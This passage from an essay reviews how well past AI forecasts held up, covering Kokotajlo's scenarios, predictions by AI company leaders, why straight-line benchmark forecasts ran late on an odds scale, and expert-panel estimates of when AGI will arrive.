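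Kokotajlo's scenario erred in both directions. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, it predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and that AI would beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025. Both happened in late 2022. But the flood of AI-written propaganda he expected did not arrive.

Asterisk introduced its interview *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026) by calling the predictions "frighteningly accurate". Getting more than half of such specific predictions fully right is impressive. But readers return to old scenarios mostly when they turn out well, so a fair test of scenario writing would also include forgotten scenarios from 2021.

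His second scenario, *AI 2027*, mostly predicted faster progress than has occurred. Todd estimates that the real pace has been 70% to 90% of the scenario's, which still makes it one of the more accurate forecasts he examined.

### Company leaders

The heads of AI companies are the clearest exception to the general pattern. By mid-August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of the 12 forecasts it tracks and marked four as missed. One was Hinton's forecast about radiologists. The other three came from company leaders:

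- Elon Musk, of xAI, predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Dario Amodei, of Anthropic, predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months.
- Sam Altman, of OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year.

The site records "the loudest public predictions about AI", so it probably makes leaders look worse than a complete list would. It also counts Altman's forecast as a plain miss, although he said only that it might happen.

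Todd suggests that when company leaders say something will happen in six months, people should expect it in six to 18. Altman's forecast roughly fits that range, since OpenAI's own researchers were relying heavily on agents by August 2026. Musk's doesn't, because no AI was better than every human at all mental work a year later.

The most important forecasts by leaders of the top AI companies cannot be scored yet. Murphy and colleagues report that these leaders expect human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, and that most of the LEAP experts reject such early dates. The correction for forecasts covering a few months may not work for milestones that nobody has reached before.

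### Why straight-line forecasts run late

Todd attributes some of his errors to the way test scores rise. When a score goes from 2% to 4%, AI has doubled the number of problems it can solve, so it is more reasonable to treat the change as similar in size to a rise from 10% to 20%. Many people instead expect the next step to add another two points.

Odds make this precise. The odds for a score p are

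odds = p / (1 − p)

Raising a forecast from 2% to 4% multiplies the odds by 2.04, and raising it from 10% to 20% multiplies them by 2.25. Raising it from 10% to 12% multiplies them by only 1.23. The table compares a forecaster who adds two points at each step with one who doubles the odds.

| Steps | Adding two points | Doubling the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 4% | 4% |
| 3 | 8% | 14% |
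| 5 | 12% | 40% |
| 7 | 16% | 72% |
| 9 | 20% | 91% |

The two forecasts are the same after one step but differ by 56 points after seven. Scores tend to follow the second pattern because a typical test has a few easy problems, many of medium difficulty and a few very hard ones. A steadily improving model therefore solves a few problems at first, then many at once, then the last few slowly.

The best FrontierMath score rose from 2% in late 2024 to 40.7% at the end of 2025. Extending that rise in a straight line for nine more months gives about 70%. Extending it on the odds scale gives about 90%, which is closer to the actual score of 94%. But OpenAI's o3 had already reached 24% in December 2024. Both methods give about 55% when started from that score, so the choice of starting point can matter more than the choice of scale.

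The odds scale can also correct forecasts that predict progress too fast, because the same improvement in odds adds fewer percentage points as scores approach 100%. Some respondents to the 2025 survey expected SWE-bench Verified scores to keep rising steeply from 72%, and their group's median forecast of 88% was seven points too high.

Todd made a second mistake. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was sensible given the uncertainty, but the faster trend continued.

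### From test scores to general intelligence

LEAP's panel still forecasts a distant date for AGI. In spring 2026, the panel used AGI to mean a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median forecast date was 2050.

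The 2050 median assumes that AGI arrives this century. The chance of that is 80%, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is only 40%. Under the same assumption, the expert's 75% point was 2065, which makes the overall chance 60% by then. Interpolating between the two dates puts the overall 50% point at about 2057.

LEAP's 2050 date was 24 years away, as far off as AI researchers had placed high-level machine intelligence in 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* leaves open whether the earlier dates in recent surveys reflect real progress or the old tendency to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead. LEAP's result looks more like the latter, especially since its definition leaves out physical work, though its panel also includes economists and policy researchers.

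Forecasters who underestimated AI's progress on tests may also be underestimating how soon AGI will arrive. The superforecasters who gave Olympiad gold a 2.3% chance also gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say AGI existed by 2030. Domain experts gave the latter a 9% chance, though only five answered. If both of the superforecasters' figures were low because they expected slow progress in general, their error on the Olympiad is a reason to raise their AGI figure. The low revenue forecasts also suggest that AGI may come sooner than forecasters expected. Dan Williams, though sympathetic to skeptics, accepts that the forecasting record on AI's abilities seems to favour those who expect rapid progress.

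Two people can predict the same test scores and still disagree by decades about AGI. Epoch AI compared respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with those who expected it later. Those who expected it later predicted slower progress on tests, and their forecasts were slightly more accurate overall. The difference was small enough to be chance, so the year's results gave little reason to prefer either group's date. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions was also almost unrelated to their views of long-term risks.

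The disagreement is often about what the tests measure. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, expects AGI to take decades largely because he thinks test scores are a poor guide to it. RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning problems, partly supports this view. AI scored 1.13 on it in 2025, above the human expert level of 1, but still could not automate AI research. The RE-Bench tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, while real research involves huge programs and many jobs running at once.

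This defence works for someone who had predicted high scores and still expected AGI to be far off. But forecasters who gave a late date because they expected low scores need to move the date or find a new argument for it.

Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters and experts surveyed by LEAP raised their forecasts of how important AI would be by 2040. On a scale where electricity is at level 8 and the rise of humans at level 10, the average forecast from the same people rose by 0.39 among superforecasters and 0.20 among experts. The superforecasters' median date for AGI was 2047, three years earlier than the experts'.
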